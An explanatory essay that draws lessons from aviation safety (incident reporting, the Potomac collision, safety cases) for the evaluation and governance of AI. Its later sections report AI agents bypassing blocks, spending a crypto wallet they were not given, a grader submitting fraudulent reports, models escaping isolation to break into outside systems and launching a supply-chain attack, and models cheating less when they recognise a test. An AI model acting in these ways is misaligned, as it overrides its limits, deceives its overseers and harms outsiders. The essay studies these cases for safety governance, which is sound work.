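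GAMA's method suggests treating developers and the nurses who helped design the tool like development test pilots. They should look for faults, but the hospital should not take their performance as evidence of how ordinary nurses would perform. For the trial, it should recruit both newly qualified and experienced nurses, and include patients who write vaguely or in a second language.

The developers of a tool that drafts replies to patients might consider it safe because nurses will catch its mistakes, while a nurse might object that they won't have time. The hospital can test this by measuring how many dangerous replies nurses approve under their usual workload. If they approve too many, the hospital could allow more time for each message or limit the tool to appointment requests. A developer could run the same kind of test on programmers who review a coding agent's changes.

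Suppose that everyone accepts the trial's results, but the developers think faster replies are worth the remaining risk and the evaluators do not. The hospital's medical director could decide whether to accept that risk after hearing from nurses and patients, because the developers benefit from a sale and will not have to treat anyone who is harmed. The nurses also have interests, including their jobs and workload, so the director should ask whether each objection concerns patients' safety, working conditions or both. All the objections deserve an answer, but a better model might resolve those about safety without resolving those about working conditions.

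If the director approves the tool over an evaluator's objection, the written decision should state what evidence would reopen it. For example, the hospital might agree to stop using the tool for symptoms if nurses miss more than one dangerous draft in 200 during monthly checks. The hospital could then act on new evidence without the evaluator having to reargue the whole case.

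## Reporting, investigating and correcting failures

A promise to reopen a safety decision does little good unless the people who made the decision hear about failures. In December 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The FAA therefore agreed to fund the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

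### One frozen display, from report to legal order

Suppose that a copilot levels off 400 feet too low because the altitude display froze for a few seconds. Leaving an assigned altitude breaks FAA rules, so the copilot has a reason to keep quiet. ASRS offers limited immunity in return for a report. The FAA may still find that the copilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the copilot's licence if four conditions hold, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

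- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the copilot in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years.
- The copilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they should have known about it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the copilot for details. They then send back the part of the form with the copilot's name, as proof of filing, and eventually destroy the original. After that, nobody can force NASA to reveal who wrote the report, but follow-up questions to the copilot are also impossible.

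If the hazard looks serious, the analysts send an alert to whoever could fix it, in this case the FAA and the manufacturer. In February 2026 they received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. After alerts in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted marking that pilots could miss in bad weather, and the FAA agreed to correct a chart that differed from the one controllers used. Both responses were voluntary, since NASA cannot order anyone to act.

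Suppose the manufacturer finds nothing wrong, and a year later the display freezes during an approach in Canada and the aircraft hits some trees. Under Annex 13, Canada investigates, and the United States takes part because the aircraft was designed there. Such investigations are meant only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Annex 13 recommends a final report within 12 months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). The investigators read the flight recorder, reproduce the fault and recommend that the FAA require new display software.

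The FAA can reject a recommendation. If it decides that the display is unsafe and that other aircraft of the type probably have the same fault, it issues an airworthiness directive. Airlines must then install the new software by a deadline or stop flying the aircraft. The copilot's report a year earlier described the same fault but did not require anyone to act.

### Just culture and safety management

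*Just culture* is a policy under which people can report honest mistakes without punishment, while recklessness and intentional violations remain punishable. The argument for it is that punishing the copilot would not repair the display and would teach other pilots to keep quiet. A careless pilot could abuse the policy by filing a report after every mistake, which is one reason for the five-year condition.

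A reporting system also needs someone to decide which mistakes were honest. Many American airlines run their own reporting programmes, in which a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, the airline cannot use it to discipline a pilot. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crimes, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification.

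Airlines also use *flight-data monitoring*, in which software searches the recordings of ordinary flights for events such as overly steep descents. This can reveal problems the crew did not notice or did not want to report, but only if the aircraft records the relevant data and someone has programmed the software to detect them.

Reports and flight data feed into a *safety management system*, an organisation's standing process for finding hazards, controlling risks and checking that the controls work. The FAA has required large airlines to have one since 2015. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), a rule that followed the 737 MAX crashes, extends the requirement to charter airlines, air-tour companies and manufacturers that both design and build an aircraft, engine or propeller. Existing manufacturers must have their systems running by May 2027. They must let employees report hazards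 confidentially and warn other companies whose work affects the safety of their products. In the invented case, the aircraft's manufacturer would have to warn the display's supplier.

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $47.4 million a year but did not quantify its benefits. It identified 39 serious accidents at charter and tour companies that a safety management system could have mitigated. This count reflects the agency's judgement about what might have happened, so it is weak evidence of how many accidents the rule will prevent.

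### More reports, less danger

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it opened. The monthly average in 2025 was about 11,000, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). These figures cannot be used to calculate an accident or incident rate, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

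The number of reports can rise while the number of dangerous events falls, because crews may become more willing to report. Suppose that crews report one in ten of 1,000 dangerous events, filing 100 reports. The next year they trust the system more and report one in five of 800 events, filing 160. Reports have risen by 60 per cent, although dangerous events have fallen by 20 per cent. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. ASRS reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

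NASA called the surge in reports in 2023 a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. By contrast, reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that safety might have improved but warned that fewer people might be taking part.

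Reports are much better evidence of how things can go wrong than of how often they do. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) use language models to build new accident scenarios from ASRS reports. They score a scenario's plausibility by whether its causes have occurred together at least once, not by how often, and leave the final judgement to experts.

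### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided with a US Army helicopter while about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, an official helicopter route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter above the Potomac's eastern bank would have been only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

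The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report, compares what different sources had recorded about close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport:

| Source | Period | Encounters | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 – August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
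| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 – February 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 85 | 26 |

The 15,214 figure is not a count of near-accidents, because controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight, and the radar data do not show when this happened. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying. They amount to about one for every 11,000 airline take-offs and landings, and all involved arriving aeroplanes.

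Most of this information existed before the collision, but the FAA had no agreed definition of "too close" and did not routinely add up the radar data. One FAA system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision.

The rate of TCAS instructions to climb or descend was also falsely reassuring. Near the airport, it was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, but TCAS does not give these instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, where the danger from Route 4 was greatest. TCAS can still announce "traffic" at that height, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record those warnings for flight-data monitoring.

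The Army monitored flight data from its Black Hawk helicopters only for maintenance, not to find unsafe flying. Radar data later showed that 49 per cent of flights on the relevant part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter operators rarely learned that they had triggered a collision-avoidance (TCAS) warning in another aircraft, though one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

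After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, gave Congress the investigators' analysis in February 2026. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) reports that members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA had not adopted the proposal. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground. The people closest to the traffic had identified the place years before the collision, so the warnings were not obvious only in hindsight.

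Despite formal protection for reporters, some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, although controllers said that they felt comfortable filing confidential reports. One specialist, who would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final, said that managers had discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". The FAA's air traffic organisation and PSA Airlines both had safety management systems, but neither system identified the risk of a collision with a helicopter.

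The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts the FAA's decisions first in its finding of probable cause. The FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, failed to review it regularly and failed to act on recommendations. The air traffic system also relied too much on pilots seeing each other. The NTSB also attributed the collision to the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, a tower team overloaded because one controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

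The investigation produced 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. They include an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved. The NTSB also wants cockpit displays that use other aircraft's broadcast positions to warn pilots. In its simulation, this equipment alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The warning the crew actually received came about 20 seconds before impact and did not include the helicopter's location.

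The NTSB had already recommended similar equipment for air-tour aircraft, but in November 2024 the FAA replied that it would not pursue further requirements. After the collision, an FAA official told the NTSB that the agency supported a much broader requirement. The FAA removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent NTSB recommendation and more than a decade after the controllers' first proposal.

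### Nineteen cases from OpenAI

Most public information about AI incidents comes from the press or from the companies themselves. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, so it will usually miss a failure that stays inside a company. Some developers must report incidents by law. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both laws focus on serious harm or danger, whereas the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also collects reports of mistakes that caused no harm.

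OpenAI has voluntarily published some cases of this less serious kind. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents on the company's disclosure page by 16 October. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another AI model, used to grade the agent's work, did not consistently flag the behaviour. In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task.

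The reports are useful because they describe what the agent did, what the safeguards missed and what OpenAI changed. The company says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and now monitors more of their activity. In September it also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

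The 19 cases have the same statistical weakness as ASRS reports. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar events it missed or left out, or how many tasks its agents performed. Most of the cases date from May or June, which could mean that the agents behaved worse then or that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly. OpenAI was also slow to discover that the model had used the wallet on 26 June, finding out only in September.

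Staff will use an internal process only if they trust whoever judges their reports. In the airline programmes, a union representative and an FAA representative help decide whether a report deserves protection. An AI company that handles reports internally makes that decision alone, even when a report criticises its managers. A just culture would also require clear rules, set in advance, about what staff may tell an outside evaluator.

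### What an AI investigator would need

An independent investigator of AI failures would first need records. Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, but an AI company can delete its logs on a schedule. At least 67 days passed before OpenAI discovered the wallet case, so a company that kept logs for only 60 days would have lost the evidence. The logs would have to include the exact model version, its instructions, actions and permissions, and any alarms from monitoring systems. The company should store them where its models cannot alter them. In OpenAI's most recent case, on 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

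The investigator would also need a legal right of access, with penalties for delay. The NTSB says the FAA repeatedly failed to supply information it had agreed to provide. A 2012 agreement lets the NTSB see pooled airline safety data only with the approval of the board that runs the programme. The reason for such limits is that airlines contribute much of the data voluntarily and might stop if it became public. AI logs may contain users' medical or business secrets, so an investigator should be able to read them without publishing them.

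Investigators of AI failures should have access to the model itself. They could give the same version of the model the same task hundreds of times, then change one safeguard and see whether the failure disappears. Air accident investigators cannot repeat a real accident this way, but the NTSB did something similar in simulation. It found that a newer collision-avoidance system, modified to give instructions down to 300 feet, would have cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent.

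Witnesses would need protection from dismissal and from having their statements used against them in court, except in cases of recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. Confidentiality would be harder to achieve than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have written a given ASRS report. Perhaps only five people worked on a particular test at an AI company, so their manager could guess who had spoken. A legal ban on retaliation would therefore matter more than removing names, and it should also cover contractors and outside evaluators.

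Finally, a regulator would need the power to order a correction. The regulator should be separate from the investigator, for the same reason that aviation separates the two. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The United States has no federal equivalent of the airworthiness directive for AI models, so an American investigator could recommend a correction but would depend on the company to make it. An effective order would name the affected versions, set a deadline and require proof that the correction worked. For the agent that took the hospital data, the company could repeat the task many times on a copy of the website and show that the agent stopped when the site blocked it.

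## Where the comparison with general-purpose AI holds and fails

AI companies can learn from aviation even if a language model is not like an aircraft. Aviation has decades of experience in deciding whether a complicated product is safe enough to release, and investigators have published detailed accounts of decisions that went wrong. AI companies that ignore this experience will probably repeat some of the accidents that produced it. Several of aviation's practices also have little to do with flying. A company can agree with a reviewer on what evidence will count before it runs the tests, ask for more evidence where a failure would be worse, and collect reports of near misses.

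General-purpose AI differs from an airliner in at least five ways, however, and each of them weakens some aviation practices more than others.

### Functions, versions and copies

A functional hazard assessment starts with a list of the system's functions. A runway detector has only one, but people may ask a general-purpose model to do tasks as different as drafting a contract and identifying a rash, so its developer cannot list its functions or grade the ways each could fail.

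The difference from aviation is smaller for a finished product than for the model inside it. Suppose an office assistant can read a calendar, send email and pay invoices of up to $500. Its developers cannot predict every request, but they can list "pays the wrong person" and "sends a confidential file to an outsider" as failure conditions and grade them by severity. A limit of ten payments a day would cap the daily loss from these payments at $5,000. This approach does not help much when the answer itself is harmful, as with bad medical advice, because the developers have no action to limit.

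Aircraft designs also change slowly. Even a revised version of an existing airliner takes years to approve, while an AI company may replace a model within weeks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI products depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. A hospital that tested a drafting tool in March could be using a different model in April.

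Heavy use makes up for some of this. Suppose an assistant completes a million tasks a day and each version lasts 60 days. If a particular failure never happened in those 60 million tasks, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that it occurs less than once in 20 million. By comparison, the world's scheduled airlines make fewer than 40 million flights a year. But this confidence depends on someone noticing the failures. A crash is hard to miss, whereas a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until a dispute years later, long after the version that wrote it has been replaced.

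Every copy of a model also makes the same errors. Aviation has this problem too, since every 737 MAX had the same flawed software, but many aircraft failures are physical and affect one part at a time. Suppose 1,000 companies each use software to check invoices, and each program has a 1 per cent chance of accepting a certain forgery. If the programs err independently, about ten companies will lose money, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If all 1,000 use the same model in the same way, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will lose money and a 1 per cent chance that all of them will. The average loss is the same, but an insurer that could easily pay ten claims might be bankrupted by 1,000. One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can reach every copy on the same day.

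### Deliberate misuse

Aviation treats safety and security as separate subjects. *此安全非彼安全* (赵, 2026), which proposes different Chinese words for the two concepts, borrows Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction. Safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about the harm its surroundings may do to it. Measures for one can undermine the other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not force open. In March 2015 a Germanwings copilot used such a door to lock the captain out, then deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

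A failure rate per hour predicts how often a system will fail only when nobody is choosing the conditions. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write malicious code unless the request uses one of a few odd phrasings, which make up one in 10,000 of all possible phrasings. Ordinary users would almost never find one. An attacker whose program tries 10,000 phrasings at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Once the attacker has found one, they can use it every time and publish it for others.

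Misuse may not involve a malfunction. A model that writes effective malicious code on request has done the task well, so an analysis limited to malfunctions will miss the danger. Aviation handles the equivalent risk largely by controlling who gets into the cockpit. AI companies restrict access to some products in a similar way. OpenAI offers its strongest cyber-defence and life-science tools only to users it has vetted, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Chatbots that anyone can open in a browser lack this control.

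### Models that recognise a test

A wing bends the same amount under a given load whether or not engineers are testing it, but a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*, and a model can acquire it without anyone intending it to. Some earlier machines also behaved differently in tests, most famously Volkswagen's diesel cars, which cut their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test, but Volkswagen's engineers had to program that.

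The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

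That figure is hard to interpret without also knowing how often the model suspects that a real task is a test. If it suspects this in 90 per cent of real tasks too, it can barely tell the difference, and its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use, but a rate of only 5 per cent would mean it can tell them apart very well. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) make a model play a research assistant inside an AI company, then study whether it sabotages safety research and whether it can distinguish tests from real use.

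A model's suspicion that it is being tested also matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

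The direction is not obvious. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong author, peralice (2026), gave models a task on which they could cheat. Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it tentative, but a fall as large as Fable 5.2's would make the results of a safety test far too optimistic.

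OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how agents respond to warnings and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a blocked file for a test of persistence might look for a way around the block.

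Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

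Aviation's methods for evaluating pilots are a better model for AI systems that can recognise a test than its methods for testing equipment, because aviation has little experience of equipment that can do this. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so GAMA wants their training to give no hint of the failure they will face. Airlines also study recordings of ordinary flights, when pilots are not performing for an examiner. OpenAI is beginning to do something similar by tracking the gap between tests and real use.

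### Downer on why airliners are reliable

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer raises a more basic doubt about what AI developers should copy. No feasible test can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, so Downer asks how airliners became so reliable anyway. He argues that formal assessment gets too much of the credit, and that stable designs and long experience in service get too little.

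Downer starts from the limits of tests. Engine makers test running engines by firing dead birds into them, but they have to choose the size, number and speed of the birds, and people can always dispute whether those choices represent a real flock. Engineers cannot list every difference between a test and the world, so some of their reasonable beliefs will be wrong. In 1988 a large section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. Downer calls this a "rational accident" because it followed from well-founded but mistaken engineering beliefs about how the fuselage would fail.

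Engineers discover such mistakes when aircraft fail in service. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so the lessons stay useful and each new airliner benefits from the experience of millions of earlier flights. A radical design has less of this experience behind it, so it should be less reliable than it appears on paper. Concorde's one fatal crash, in 2000, gave it a far worse record per flight than ordinary airliners. It had carried passengers for 24 years by then, but its small fleet had made only about 90,000 flights.

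The Boeing 787 allows a more direct comparison between a forecast and the result. Boeing had estimated that the aircraft's new lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In early 2013 the NTSB said that two had done so in fewer than 100,000 hours, at least 200 times the predicted rate.

Defenders of formal assessment can reply that it still finds design faults. In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke in a ground test at 1.45 times the greatest load expected in service, just short of the required 1.5, and Airbus strengthened it. In 2024 Boeing paused test flights of its 777X after finding damage to a part that connects the engine to the wing. Faults found before an aircraft enters service don't appear in accident statistics, so assessment looks less useful than it is. Assessment also helps keep designs stable, because a manufacturer that changes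 less of a design has less to prove again.

The two positions are compatible, because assessment can remove most faults while service experience reveals the ones it missed. They differ mainly on how much a clean assessment proves about a new design, and the 787's batteries are a good reason to side with Downer. But his argument does not show that a company could safely skip the assessment, since a new design has no service record to use instead.

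Downer's view implies that developers of a new AI system should start with uses where a failure would do limited damage, change little from one version to the next, and raise the stakes only as the system's record grows. It also implies that no pre-release assessment can justify great confidence if a single failure would be catastrophic. The reply implies that developers should test as hard as possible before release, so that testers find faults before users do.

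AI companies already argue from the record of earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from its models is low, partly because experience with earlier Anthropic models makes a severe, pervasive and undiscovered problem unlikely in the models it covers. This is the kind of inheritance that Downer describes, and it is reasonable if successive models behave alike. The comparison of Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 suggests they may not. One line about testing barely affected the older model's cheating but cut the newer one's by about four-fifths, so experience with the first would have been a poor guide to the second.

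### A safety case for one claim

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose an online shop wants to let an AI agent update its customer records. One small part of the safety case might be:

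- **Claim:** The agent will not delete customer records.
- **Argument:** The agent can reach the database only through a gateway that has no delete command, and it cannot alter or bypass the gateway.
- **Evidence:** An engineer's review of the gateway's code, a list of every account with access to the database, and a report from testers who spent a week trying to get past the gateway.

A reviewer then looks for *defeaters*, which are reasons the claim could be false despite the evidence. For example, an old backup program on the same computer might contain an administrator's password. The reviewer should also ask whether the claim is the right one. An agent that replaced every customer's address with a blank would delete no records but still ruin the database.

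The shop could instead base its argument on the agent's behaviour. If the agent deleted nothing in 3,000 independent trials, the shop could be 95 per cent confident that it deletes something in fewer than one task in 1,000, provided it behaves the same way outside the trials. But the agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and an update to the model would make the trials out of date. The argument from the gateway is less vulnerable to both problems, but a more capable model might find a way through the gateway that the testers missed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar case in which the company's models, during its own cybersecurity evaluations, got around controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

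Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases, including those in aviation, assume well-defined boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that modern AI has none of these. They propose reusable templates for particular difficulties, such as updating a model or judging a system when nobody knows the right answers. In the second case, a developer may have to claim that the AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because often nobody formally assessed those people or that software either. The templates can keep a developer from omitting part of the argument, but the developer still needs evidence for each part.

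Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), compare AI companies' safety frameworks with the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls. They worry that the companies draw the boundaries of the system too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories that would justify realistic levels of confidence. In the shop's case, a boundary drawn around the model alone would leave out the gateway and the forgotten password. Bloomfield and Rushby favour safety cases, but they stress that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and that everyday methods do not scale up to provide it. Thousands of successful trials may be enough for a tool that suggests recipes, but they are almost no evidence that a system meets a one-in-a-billion failure target.

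In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers a model's progress from research to use by staff and then to public release. According to 日本時事新聞, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. These are substantial commitments, but OpenAI still judges its own evidence.

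Outside review of such arguments has begun on a small scale. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, assessed part of Anthropic's argument. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

The comparison with aviation makes safety cases look a little better proven than they are. The FAA approves airliners mainly by checking that they comply with each rule, and safety cases are more typical of nuclear power and British military aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, but that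 the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI company could make the same mistake if it writes its safety case after deciding to release the model.

### Who pays for a failure

Even a good method depends on people having reasons to use it properly, and aviation gives them strong ones. A crash makes headlines around the world, and within hours the public knows which airline and manufacturer were involved. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must pay proven losses of up to roughly $200,000 for a passenger's death in an accident on an international flight, even if it did nothing wrong. It must also pay proven losses above that amount unless it can show that it was not negligent. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Crashes can also frighten people away from flying with any airline, which gives airlines a reason to help their competitors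 stay safe.

These incentives did not prevent the MAX crashes. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient model. That competition was an immediate threat to Boeing's sales, while any losses from a crash were uncertain and far in the future.

AI companies face similar competition, but many of the harms are harder to see. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and one in a million leads someone to make a fatal medical decision. That would be 100 deaths a day, about as many as if a small airliner crashed daily. But they would occur in 100 different places, and most of the families might never connect them with the chatbot. Those who did would struggle to prove in court that its advice was the cause. The company would therefore have little reason to fear any single death, and its competitors would have even less reason to.

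In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt looked for signs that competition was making aviation companies careless with AI and found little evidence of such a "race to the bottom". Companies were slow to use AI in safety-critical functions, in an industry with strict regulation and a cautious culture. The study is dated, since it came out before EASA's guidance on learning assurance and the boom in chatbots, but it remains useful evidence that competition does not always erode safety. However, aviation had regulators decades before it had AI, so Hunt's finding may not apply to companies that developed general-purpose models before most of the rules existed.

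In a policy paper, OpenAI itself calls for government measures "that shift incentives" and make it easier to monitor and coordinate the pace of development. In a separate statement, it asks for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and a voluntary effort by the leading companies in the meantime. These requests suggest that OpenAI considers the present incentives too weak, but they are not purely evidence of concern, because a large company may also benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

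AI companies sometimes pause their work without a legal order. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot over the internet. But a company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Boeing and Airbus risk less by taking time over a safety test, because both must pass much the same tests to sell an airliner in the United States or Europe.
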